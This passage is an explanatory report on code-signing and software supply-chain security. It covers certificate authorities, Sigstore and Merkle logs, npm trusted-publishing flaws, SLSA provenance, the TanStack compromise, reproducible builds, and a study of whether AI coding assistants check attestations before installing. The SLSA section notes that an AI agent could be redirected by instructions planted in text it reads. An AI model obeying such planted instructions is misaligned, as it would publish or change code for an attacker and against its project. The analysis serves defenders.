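An attacker needs only one CA in the root store to fail. Suppose there are n CAs and each has a probability p of wrongly issuing a certificate in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

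1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 50 CAs has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Over ten years, it rises to more than 99%. To bring the yearly chance down to 1%, each CA could fail only about once in 5,000 years. These numbers are illustrative, and a 1% failure rate is low if a single certificate on malware counts as a failure, since Zhao and colleagues found malware with certificates from 46 CAs.

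Real CAs do not fail independently, because they consult some of the same company databases and several brands can have one owner. If all 50 always failed together, the chance of at least one failure in a given year would be only 1%, but a failure would affect every CA. If no two ever failed in the same year, the chance would be 50%.

CAs also differ in quality, and attackers can look for the worst. Suppose 49 CAs each have a 0.1% chance of failure and one has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one failure is about 24%, but it falls to less than 5% without the weak CA. Removing one bad CA can do more good than improving all the others, if someone can identify it. In the data from Zhao and colleagues, Sectigo, COMODO and WoSign accounted for a much larger share of abused certificates than of certificates on harmless software, while Microsoft did unusually well. But those data end in 2024,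 before Fox Tempest began abusing Microsoft's signing service.

Apple's Developer ID system has only one authority and so avoids this multiplication, but nobody can easily remove that authority if it fails.

### What certificate authorities still contribute

Certificates make malware more expensive to distribute. In 2018, criminals could buy a basic code-signing certificate for $299 and an EV certificate with an established reputation in Windows for $1,599 (Barysevich, 2018, *The Use of Counterfeit Code Signing Certificates Is on the Rise*). Fox Tempest charged $5,000 to $9,000 for its service. The two offers are too different to show that prices have risen, but criminals would not pay thousands of dollars if unsigned malware worked just as well. The cost probably deters small-time criminals more than ransomware gangs, who can expect to earn far more than that from a single victim.

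Revoking a certificate can also let defenders disable many files at once. In the data from Zhao and colleagues, one certificate had been used to sign 2,089 pieces of malware. The CA had not revoked it, though one properly dated revocation could have invalidated all those signatures. Microsoft did revoke more than a thousand certificates that it attributed to Fox Tempest. Revocation isn't a complete remedy, however. *Obtain Capabilities*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' methods, records that the group Mustang Panda has used revoked certificates for its malware.

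Finally, signatures leave evidence, even when the name in the certificate is false. Expel's *Reading the certificate leaves* (Walton, 2026) uses certificates to help distinguish two teams within the criminal group behind the DigiCert breach. The full extent of the breach came to light because the attacker had to attach the certificates to files that outsiders could examine. But they could study only the certificates they found on malware. If there had been a public record of every code-signing certificate, DigiCert's customers could have looked for certificates in their own names before any malware appeared.

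## Short-lived certificates and public logs

A thief with a publisher's signing key can use it for as long as the certificate lasts, up to 460 days, and nobody can look up everything the key has signed. Sigstore, a free, open-source signing service, reduces both problems by issuing certificates that expire after ten minutes and recording signatures in a public log.

Sigstore grew out of open-source development, where many developers never bought a certificate. They generated their own keys with a program such as PGP and published the public key themselves. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems with this. Developers had to keep a private key safe for years, and users had no reliable way to tell whose public key they had and might not notice if a project's signer changed. Where registries left signing optional, few developers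 signed, so few users checked. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, eventually stopped supporting PGP signatures.

### A Sigstore signature, step by step

Suppose the developers of the parsing library sign version 2.3 with Sigstore:

1. **Identity.** A developer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. The provider issues a token, a short signed statement that names the account, the service the token is meant for and the time it expires. The format is OpenID Connect, which many websites use to let people log in with a Google account. If a build system makes the release, the token names the code repository and the workflow, which is the file of build instructions.
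2. **Certificate.** The developer's computer generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs a short message to prove that it holds the private key. Fulcio verifies the token, issues a certificate that binds the public key to the account for ten minutes, and enters the certificate in a public log.
3. **Signature.** The computer computes s = Sign(sk, H(m)), as in ordinary code signing, and then discards the private key.
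4. **Log entry.** The computer sends the file's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures. Rekor checks that they match, adds an entry and returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The original Rekor also signed the time of entry, but the version released in 2025 leaves this to a separate timestamp authority.
5. **Verification.** The company checks the signature, the certificate chain up to Fulcio's root, the proof from Rekor, and that the signature dates from within the ten minutes. It then compares the account and the identity provider with the ones it expected.

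Anyone with a Google account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so a consumer who skips the final comparison will accept software from anybody. Fulcio doesn't investigate companies as an ordinary CA does. Its certificate shows that the signer controls an account, and the consumer still has to find out which account belongs to the library's developers.

A Sigstore certificate is valid for ten minutes, so an attacker who recovers the private key a day later would also need a false timestamp to use it. Sigstore therefore does without revocation and avoids the difficult choice of a revocation date. But a malicious file signed within the ten minutes keeps its valid signature, so the registry has to remove the file or consumers have to block it by its digest.

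### Trusted publishing

Registries use the same kind of token to decide who may upload a package. Developers used to store a publishing token, in effect a password, in their build system. In August 2026 a worm spread through npm, mostly by stealing these stored tokens and publishing infected versions of the victims' own packages with them. Endor Labs, a security company, verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages and expected to find more.

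Trusted publishing lets developers publish packages without storing a publishing token. In the package's npm settings, they enter the GitHub account, repository and workflow file that may publish it. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues an identity token. The registry checks who issued the token, whom it identifies and whether it is addressed to npm, according to Optimism, a software developer that uses the system. The registry then returns a credential that works for one package and lasts for minutes. PyPI introduced this method in 2023, and its credentials last 15 minutes. npm followed in July 2025.

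npm is also making stored tokens less useful. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set a default lifetime of 7 days and a maximum of 90 for new tokens that can publish, which previously could last indefinitely. From January 2027, tokens that bypass two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish a package without a person's approval, according to The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

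In the TanStack attack, malicious code read an identity token from the memory of a build machine and published with it directly, as SLSA (2026) explains. The claim in npm's documentation that trusted-publishing tokens "cannot be extracted or reused" is therefore too strong. A short lifetime helps against someone who finds a token in an old log file, but an attacker already inside the build can use the token before it expires.

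### The tree behind the log

A public log is of little use if its operator can delete entries unnoticed. Rekor guards against this with a Merkle tree, a structure Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s that condenses any number of entries into a single digest.

Take a log with eight entries. The operator hashes each one to get h₁ to h₈ and then hashes neighboring digests together in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆), h₇₈ = H(h₇, h₈)

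h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)

R₈ = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

The last digest, R₈, is the root of the tree. The operator signs it and publishes it with the number of entries. Suppose version 2.3 is entry 3. The company can compute h₃ from the entry itself, and the operator sends it three more digests as proof:

| Digest in the proof | What the company computes |
|---|---|
| h₄ | h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄) |
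| h₁₂ | h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) |
| h₅₆₇₈ | R₈ = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈) |

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't there, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same digest. Each additional digest in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n digests. For a billion entries, the proof needs 30 digests, which take up 960 bytes with SHA-256. The digests of all the entries would take up 32 gigabytes.

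An inclusion proof concerns one version of the tree. The operator must also be able to show that a later version only added entries, which takes a consistency proof. Suppose the company saved the root when the log had six entries:

R₆ = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆)

The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The company hashes the first two together and checks that it gets the old root. It then computes H(h₁₂₃₄, H(h₅₆, h₇₈)) and checks that it gets the new root. If the operator had altered entry 3 in the meantime, h₁₂₃₄ would be different and one of the two checks would fail.

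### Why someone has to watch

The operator could still keep two logs and show one to the company and the other to the library's developers. Each log would pass every check, and the developers would never see the entry for a malicious release that the company had accepted. To catch this, people who use the log must compare the roots they received, or independent parties called witnesses can do it for them. A witness remembers the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof for the next one and signs the new root if the proof is correct. A consumer who requires signatures from several witnesses can be deceived only if those witnesses cooperate with the operator or fail to do their job.

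Witnesses don't know which entries are legitimate. If Rekor contains a signature from the developers' account, only the developers can tell whether one of them made it, so they have to search the log regularly for their own names or have a program do it.

They may also find out too late. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that an attacker took over a maintainer's account on 9 September 2026 and released a malicious version of the package dforge-mcp, which remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. If the maintainer had checked the log once a day at a random time, there would have been about a 2.5% chance of a check falling in that interval. But the record of the release is still in Sigstore's log and identifies the attacker's commit, the exact change to the source code. The security company CloudSEK published its analysis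 eleven days after the attack.

### Certificate Transparency and code signing

Public logs were first used for website certificates. After the DigiNotar break-in of 2011, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of logs that uses the same kind of tree. A CA submits each certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it, usually within a day. Chrome rejects certificates issued since the end of April 2018 if they lack these promises, so an attacker who deceives a CA can't use the false certificate against Chrome users without making it public.

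In September 2015, Google found through the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a CA owned by Symantec, had issued it during a test. After further errors were discovered, Chrome and other browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

In a more recent case, the internet company Cloudflare did not properly watch the logs for certificates issued for one of its own addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned about them only in September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare runs a monitoring service for such logs, but admitted that its own alerts had not covered this address. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

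Public logs cover only part of code signing. The CA/Browser Forum's rules don't require CAs to log code-signing certificates, and Windows doesn't require proof of logging when it checks a signature. Fulcio logs its certificates, but they can't be used for Authenticode. Since 2019, the Go programming language has had a different kind of log, which records a digest for each version of a public package. It doesn't record who signed the package, but it ensures that everyone who requests version 2.3 gets the same file, so an attacker cannot send a different file to one victim without leaving a public trace.

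A log of all code-signing certificates would probably help against some of the abuses described earlier more than others. The people whose identities Fox Tempest stole could have found certificates in their own names if they had thought to look. DigiCert's customers would have found the abuse harder to spot, because they had ordered the certificates that the attacker collected. The log entry would have seemed normal unless the customer realized that its certificate hadn't been activated yet. If a criminal gets a certificate for his own shell company, there is no impersonated company to complain, though researchers could look for patterns among new companies.

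### Requiring several keys

Sigstore moves the job of holding keys that last for years to the operators of Fulcio and Rekor and to whoever distributes those services' public keys. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates that Justin Samuel, Justin Cappos and colleagues published in 2010, assumes that attackers will eventually steal some such long-lived keys.

TUF uses separate keys for separate purposes. The root keys sign a list of the other valid keys, and their holders can keep them offline. Other keys sign the list of available files and their digests. An online server uses another key to sign a short statement, valid for perhaps a day, of which list is current. A consumer's computer rejects an expired statement or a list older than the last one it accepted. Unlike ordinary signatures, these checks help stop an attacker from passing off an old version of the library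 as the latest one.

For any of these jobs, TUF can require signatures from at least t of n keys. Sigstore distributes the public keys of Fulcio and Rekor this way and requires three of five root keys. Suppose an attacker has a probability p of stealing any given key in a year, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least three of the five is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 1%, this comes to about 1 in 100,000. If any one of the five were enough, as with CAs in a root store, the chance would be about 5%. The project can also recover from the theft of one key, because the other holders can sign a new list of root keys that omits it. Consumers' computers accept the new list if it has enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones.

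This calculation depends on the keys being independent, and five keys on the same server are hardly better than one. Requiring five signatures doesn't help either if five careful people all sign whatever the build system gives them. A higher threshold also makes it easier to lose control by accident, since a project that needs three of five keys cannot replace its root list after losing three.

### The identity provider as an authority

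Fulcio and npm rely on an identity provider to verify users, so anyone who takes over an account, or the provider itself, can get valid certificates and publish packages. An organization that uses npm may depend on GitHub to store its source code, run its builds and issue its identity tokens, and GitHub also owns the registry. GitHub is probably better at protecting keys than most volunteers are. But the developers have replaced a secret they controlled with an account whose security depends on GitHub and on everyone who can change the repository.

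On 1 June 2026, someone with a stolen maintainer account published worm-infected versions of more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. The attacker put a false release workflow on temporary branches, which are separate lines of development within a repository, without changing the protected main branch. npm accepted the releases. Its configuration has fields for the repository and the workflow file's name, but not for the branch.

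The August worm also began with a stolen GitHub account. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes how the attacker released infected versions of keyv, a widely used library, from its real repository. Trusted publishing did not protect against this, but it would have helped limit the spread, most of which relied on stored tokens that trusted publishing makes unnecessary. npm now makes its most important accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address, according to GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, but this does not protect the GitHub accounts that control the workflows.

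### A recycled name on npm

An accurate identity token can also authorize the wrong person if the name in it now belongs to someone else. In June 2026, the security company Bloom Security reported such a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. According to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), npm recorded the name of the repository allowed to publish each package. GitHub's tokens also include permanent numbers for the repository and its owner, but npm did not check them.

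Suppose the library's developers authorize the repository "parserteam/parser" and then rename their account "parserlabs", which frees the old name. An attacker registers it, creates a repository called "parser", adds a workflow with the right filename and runs it. GitHub issues a token that correctly identifies the workflow as belonging to parserteam/parser. npm finds that name in its settings and lets the attacker publish a new version of the library, even though the attacker hasn't stolen a credential or forged a signature.

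Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), which quotes Bloom's account, adds that the attack worked only if nobody had yet published the package from the authorized repository, because npm started checking the permanent number after the first release. GitHub also retires some popular names when their owners leave, but Bloom says it counted only names that an attacker could claim.

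GitHub already knew about the danger of recycled names when Bloom reported the flaw. Six weeks earlier, on 23 April, GitHub (2026) had announced that it would add the permanent numbers to the identity field that cloud services check, because the new owner of a recycled name could otherwise get tokens with the same identity as the previous owner's. GitHub confirmed Bloom's report on 9 June and announced the fix for npm on 2 October. An authorization now expires after 48 hours unless the developers publish with it, and the first release ties it to the permanent number. Until that release, the flaw can still be exploited for up to 48 hours. Bloom says that npm's arrangement with GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, has the same weakness, and does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

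Help Net Security advises users to check that a package's build record names the repository they expect. In the example, this check would work for a company that knew about the move to "parserlabs", but it would fail for one that still had the old name in its files, because the build record would show that name.

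## Records of how software was built

The company can use a build record to identify the repository and exact source code from which version 2.3 of the parsing library was built. If the build platform signs the record, the record becomes an attestation, a signed statement about an artifact. The company can then compare the build with what it expected, and other people can repeat the build.

### One attestation, field by field

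Suppose the developers release version 2.3 from the repository "parserlabs/parser" with GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. DevGuard, a maker of software-security tools, compares the resulting attestation to a letter in an envelope. The envelope carries the signature, which works the same way whatever the letter contains. The letter is a statement in a format called in-toto. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* requires it to identify the artifacts by their digests and to give the type of claim, which might concern a build, a test or a code review. The claim itself comes last. Here it is a build record in SLSA's format:

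| Field | Value for version 2.3 | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Made with a Sigstore certificate for the release workflow | Verifies it and checks that this signer may vouch for this builder |
| Subject | SHA-256 digest 9f2c… | Compares it with the digest of the downloaded file |
| Build type | GitHub Actions workflow | Uses it to interpret the other fields |
| External parameters | Repository parserlabs/parser, branch main, instructions in release.yml | Compares them with what it expected |
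| Resolved dependencies | Source commit 7c41… and other known inputs | Finds the exact source code to read or rebuild |
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub | Decides whether to trust it |
| Run details | Run number, start and end times | Finds the logs after an incident |

The commit number is itself a digest, so it fixes the whole source tree, including the build instructions in release.yml.

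The company has to treat these fields differently. SLSA requires consumers to check the external parameters, which it treats as untrusted because whoever starts a build may be able to choose them. The builder field represents everything the platform relies on to run the build faithfully and record it truthfully, including the hardware and the staff. Checking the attestation can't confirm that all of these are reliable, so the company has to decide in advance which builders it trusts and which signers it accepts for each. For example, GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build.

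Even at SLSA's highest build level, the record's list of dependencies is only a best effort, so it may omit files that the build used. SLSA also lets the build steps report the digest of their own output, so malicious code that runs during the build may be able to choose which file the attestation describes.

### Build levels and source levels

SLSA's *Build* grades build platforms and their records:

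| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Against mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the official repository |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing secrets away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build |

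SLSA calls an L1 record "trivial to bypass or forge". Forging an L2 record takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one, and forging an L3 record should be beyond most attackers. The record has no field for the level, so the consumer has to infer it from the identity of the build platform, which requires knowing how well that platform isolates its builds.

These levels don't cover how the source code was produced. Version 1.2 of the standard therefore added a source track with four levels, described in SLSA's *Source*. L1 requires a version control system. L2 requires an unbroken history and a record of who changed what, made at the time of each change. L3 also requires the system to enforce the project's own rules, such as passing tests before a change goes in. L4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

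SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so a change written by one developer and reviewed only by an AI doesn't meet L4. But a project may give a "trusted robot" a standing exception, for instance to update dependencies, as long as nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. That condition suits a simple script better than an AI agent, because someone may be able to change what the agent does by planting instructions in the text it reads, without touching its code.

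An artifact's level is also independent of the levels of its dependencies. The invoicing program could reach L3 even if it includes a library with no build record. SLSA is drafting another track for the build machine, which would record how its operator created and deployed the system image that builds run on.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. SLSA compares an SBOM to the ingredient label on food, and SLSA's own rules to the handling standards that make the label credible. The SBOM for the company's invoicing program would list every library inside, including version 2.3 of the parser. If someone discovers a flaw in version 2.3, the company can search its SBOMs for every program that contains that version.

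The SBOM would not show which source code the parser came from or which machine built it. Provenance can list dependencies too, but these are inputs to the build, such as a compiler, and some never become part of the program. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main SBOM formats. A producer can put either kind of list inside an in-toto statement and sign it, which protects the list from later changes but doesn't make it complete. Even an accurate SBOM could list a malicious library under its correct name and version.

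### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries that many developers use to build websites. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports. Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote an account of the attack the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. Times in the account are in UTC.

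The day before, the attacker had copied TanStack's repository on GitHub and added malicious code to the copy. The attacker listed the commit's author as "claude", with a made-up email address that had no connection to Anthropic's model. Anyone can do this, because committers type in the author's name themselves.

At about 10:49 on 11 May the attacker proposed a change to the real repository. The main automated check waited for a maintainer's approval, which never came. But another workflow, which measured the size of the packages, started immediately and ran the attacker's code. That workflow could write to a cache, a store of downloaded dependencies that TanStack's workflows shared to save time. At 11:29 it saved a cache containing files the attacker had altered. Two minutes later the attacker removed all the changes from the proposal, closed it and deleted the branch.

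Nearly eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files from the cache, and the attacker's code ran on the release machine. It took the identity token that TanStack used for trusted publishing and uploaded the first malicious versions at 19:20:39. Another routine fix had meanwhile started a second run, which uploaded a second version of each package at 19:26:14. The malicious code had broken the tests in both runs, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but this didn't stop the attacker's uploads, which went directly to npm.

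Installing one of these versions also ran a program that collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm. If the victim maintained other packages, the program published infected versions of those too. According to SLSA, the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket linked the attack to a campaign that its operators called "Mini Shai-Hulud". The campaign had begun on 29 April and had recently hit packages related to SAP, the business-software company.

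One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company says in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the attackers reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. It hired the security company Mandiant for an independent audit.

TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. Linsley says they found it within about 20 minutes, though his timeline puts the public report at about 19:50, closer to half an hour after the first upload. TanStack could not remove most of the packages itself, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. Waiting for npm to remove them gave people hours more in which they could install the malware. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

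A stranger's code got into a cache that the project's own workflows used, then from the cache into the release run, and from there into the registry. According to traeai's copy, blocking any one of these three steps would have stopped the attack. Whoever wrote the size-measuring workflow had tried to block the first by giving the untrusted part read-only permission, without realizing that this permission did not apply to the cache.

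### An accurate record of a compromised build

GitLab's security advisory describes the result as malware published "under a trusted identity". The malicious packages came with valid provenance, which correctly named TanStack's repository, the release workflow on its main branch and a machine hosted by GitHub. A company that compared every field with what it expected would have accepted the packages.

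Reading the source code linked in the record would not have revealed the malware either, because the malware came from the cache and the main branch was clean.

Write c for the source code, w for the build instructions and e for everything else that reaches the build machine. The finished file is then

m = build(c, w, e).

The attestation links the hash of a software package to its source code, its build workflow and the builder. A company that reads the source code and workflow cannot conclude anything about the package unless it also knows that the other inputs to the build were harmless, and the signature gives no evidence of that. In the TanStack attack, the source code and workflow were exactly as recorded, but the attacker controlled some of the other inputs.

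In several later attacks the attacker changed c or w instead. In June, a false workflow on temporary branches of Red Hat's repositories replaced w. The attackers who released infected versions of keyv in August and of dforge-mcp in September (the GHAPPIER campaign) had taken over accounts with permission to change the projects. An auditor has more to examine in these cases. Someone who read the attacker's commit to dforge-mcp before installing it had a chance of finding the malware.

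### What provenance's defenders reply

Several reports claimed that the TanStack packages had L3 attestations, which would have meant that SLSA's strongest build level had failed. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2. An L3 platform must prevent one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, and keep its signing secrets out of reach of the build steps. In the formula, L3 restricts what can get into e. SLSA says a platform meeting these requirements would have prevented the attack.

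That is correct under the standard. But professional security writers got the level wrong, and an ordinary consumer who sees a valid attestation will probably do no better. L3 also depends on a trusted party. To reach L3 on GitHub, a project has to run its builds through a shared workflow that it doesn't write, so whoever controls that workflow could compromise every project that uses it. An L3 platform will also build malicious source code. By SLSA's own account, it "cannot vouch for" a build once an attacker's code is running inside the trusted workflow.

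Provenance protects better against an attacker who has only stolen a password for uploading packages. This attacker can publish a file but can't produce an attestation showing that the official repository built it. SignPath's *SLSA in Enterprise Environments* cites malicious releases of axios, a popular JavaScript library, as a case where routine checks of attestations can block the attack automatically. These checks only help if they reject packages without attestations, since otherwise the attacker can leave the attestation out.

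SLSA recommends requiring evidence about the source code as well as the build. This should have caught the Red Hat releases, because a temporary, unprotected branch would have no record that its changes went through the project's review process. It would not have helped with TanStack, where the malicious code could reach the release machine without anyone's approval. Projects with a single maintainer cannot meet the two-person requirement.

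Another proposal is to watch for releases from failed runs, since both of TanStack's malicious runs failed. SLSA estimates that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems too optimistic for an alert sent only to TanStack, because outsiders raised the alarm in about half an hour and much of the remaining delay came from waiting for npm to remove the packages. An automatic block by npm would have done more, but the two uploads arrived eight and six seconds before their runs ended, so npm would have had to hold each release until its run was over.

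Linsley's complaint about trusted publishing is that once a project has set it up, any code that runs in the release workflow can publish without a person reviewing each release. He suggests either going back to short-lived tokens with manual review or checking which step of the workflow a release came from. Manual review would probably have stopped these uploads, because no maintainer was expecting 84 of them, but it would also bring back some of the work that trusted publishing was meant to save.

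### Whether AI assistants read the records

All of this assumes that somebody checks the record before installing the software, and AI coding assistants now do much of the installing. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), Pengyin Shan of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications tested whether they check. Shan fixed the hypothesis, the projects and the analysis in a deposit dated 22 August 2026, eight days before the first trial, so that the results could not influence the design. The deposit had restricted access until the paper came out.

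The study used six research-software projects, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computers, drawn from a collection of 87 by seeded random selection. Shan made nine copies of each. One was unmodified. Four each had one addition, which was an SBOM, a signed release, a build attestation or a statement of the project's official channels, and another copy had all four. In two copies, the signature or attestation came from an identity that the project had not declared, as it might after a hijacking. The last copy had contradictory information about the project, modeled on real inconsistencies.

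In each trial, an assistant received one copy in an isolated container and had to install it. One version of the assistant asked for approval before every command, and a script always granted it. The other ran commands directly. Shan scored the trials from the container's logs and ignored what the assistants claimed to have done. Three models made up the registered study of 1,920 trials, and a smaller supplement covered three stronger ones, using only the unmodified copies and those with all four signals:

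| Model | Trials | Opened a signal before deciding | Ran a verification command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (supplement) | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 | 0 |

In the registered study, an assistant opened a signal in 9 of 1,920 trials, or 0.5%. In three of the nine, it ran out of turns or produced unreadable output and never installed anything. Eight of the nine came from the 1,344 trials in which Shan had added a signal, and none came from the 384 with unmodified copies, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.50). Asking for approval made no visible difference. Assistants that asked opened a signal in 3 of 960 trials, and those that did not ask opened one in 6 of 960.

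No assistant ran a command to verify a signature or an attestation in any of the 2,114 trials, so false signatures worked as well as genuine ones. Claude Fable 5 did no more checking than Claude Sonnet 5, although it cost about $1.00 per trial compared with about $0.10. But the supplement is too small to rule out occasional checking by the stronger models. Fable's trials stopped at 50 of the planned 72 when the study reached its spending limit, and zero checks in 50 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 7%.

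The total of 1,920 trials also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Qwen, a small model run on a laptop-class computer, accounts for 1,200 of them and took about two turns in each, so it hardly looked at the projects. Of Claude Sonnet 5's 360 trials, 156 hit the turn limit or ended in unreadable output. All nine positive trials came from two of the six projects. Each version of the assistant used a single fixed prompt.

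The setting may also have discouraged checking. The assistant received a local copy of the project with a request to install it, and could reasonably have assumed that the user already trusted it. The container had no network access, so the assistant could not consult a public log, and most installation commands failed because they could not download what they needed. Shan lists only the build tools for Python packages as pre-installed, so it is unclear whether the assistant had a program for verifying signatures. The study also has no human comparison group, and many developers would probably have installed the software without checking too.

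These objections weaken the estimate of how often assistants would check in ordinary use, but they are a weaker explanation for why assistants almost never opened a file included in the project they were installing. Shan concludes that the program that runs the model, rather than the model itself, should verify signatures and attestations before every installation and log the result. The study did not test such a program, which would at first have little to verify in this field. In an earlier sample of 30 supercomputing and quantum-computing projects, Shan found two with signed releases, one with a build attestation and none with an SBOM.

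## Rebuilding software to check it, and the problem of the compiler

The company can check the build platform's work on version 2.3 of the parsing library without relying on the platform's own record of the build. To do this, someone else builds the library from the same source code and compares the two files. If the files match, nobody altered the first build unless the same alteration also got into the second.

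The comparison requires a reproducible build. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is that anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the file bit for bit. In the earlier notation, m = build(c, w, e), the rebuilder uses the same source c and instructions w but independently supplies e, which is everything else that reaches the build machine. The new e has to match the old one in details that legitimately affect the result, such as the compiler version, but it should not contain anything an attacker put on the original machine.

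### Why honest builds differ

Two honest builds of the same source often produce different files, for reasons such as these:

| What varies | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The build writes the current date into the file | Use the date of the last source change instead |
| Path | Error messages contain the name of the developer's folder | Build in a fixed folder, or have the compiler replace the name |
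| Order | The computer lists the source files in a different order | Sort the list first |
| Tools | A newer compiler translates the same code differently | Record the exact versions and install them again |
| Randomness | The compiler makes up random internal names | Fix the starting value of the random number generator |

Levsen's list of common causes of differences between builds has "timestamps" six times, then build paths and "all the rest", which he says might include backdoors. Harmless differences are a security problem because a malicious difference is hard to spot among hundreds of them.

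Levsen works on reproducibility for Debian, a widely used version of Linux. When Debian builds a package, it saves a file that describes the build environment. A program called rebuilderd uses this file to recreate the environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the one Debian distributes. Levsen knows of five or six such rebuilders for Debian and asks others to set up more, so that users don't have to put all their trust in him.

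### How much software can be rebuilt

Levsen's figures for Debian are from May 2026. "Trixie" is Debian's current release, and "forky" is the next. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) covers more than 709,000 builds of packages from Nix, another large software collection. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, reports on IzzyOnDroid, a repository of Android apps.

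| Collection | Reproducible |
|---|---|
| Debian forky, packages for any processor | 98.3% |
| Debian forky, packages for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors | 97.2% |
| Debian trixie, packages for any processor | 91.7% |
| Debian trixie, packages for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors | 95.6% |
| Security updates for trixie, 64-bit Intel and AMD | 82.7% |
| Nix, 2017–2023 | 69% to 91% |
| IzzyOnDroid, June 2026 | 66.7% |

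The Debian figures come from rebuilders that copy the original build conditions as closely as they can. Debian also runs a stricter test that deliberately varies the conditions to find out what affects the result, so a package can pass one test and fail the other. Packages may also become harder to reproduce as they age. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) points out that the Nix study cannot separate such an effect from real improvement over the years. Failing to rebuild a five-year-old library therefore gives a company little reason to suspect an attack.

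In May 2026 Debian started to enforce reproducibility. According to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), its software now keeps a package out of the next release if the package is new and rebuilders cannot reproduce it, or if an existing package stops being reproducible. Packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now, and developers can ask for exceptions.

### Google's OSS Rebuild

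npm and PyPI do not require developers to supply an equivalent of Debian's environment file. OSS Rebuild, which Suozzo (2025), in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, announced for Google, tries to work out the build without the developers' help. Its software infers the build instructions from a package's published files and metadata, builds the package from the public source code and compares the result with the file in the registry. If they match, Google publishes a build record that meets SLSA's L3. The project covers npm, PyPI and crates.io, the registry for the Rust language.

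Before comparing the files, OSS Rebuild removes differences presumed harmless, such as how the archive was compressed. This lets many more packages pass, but a match does not cover the removed details, so someone has to make sure that those details cannot affect what the program does.

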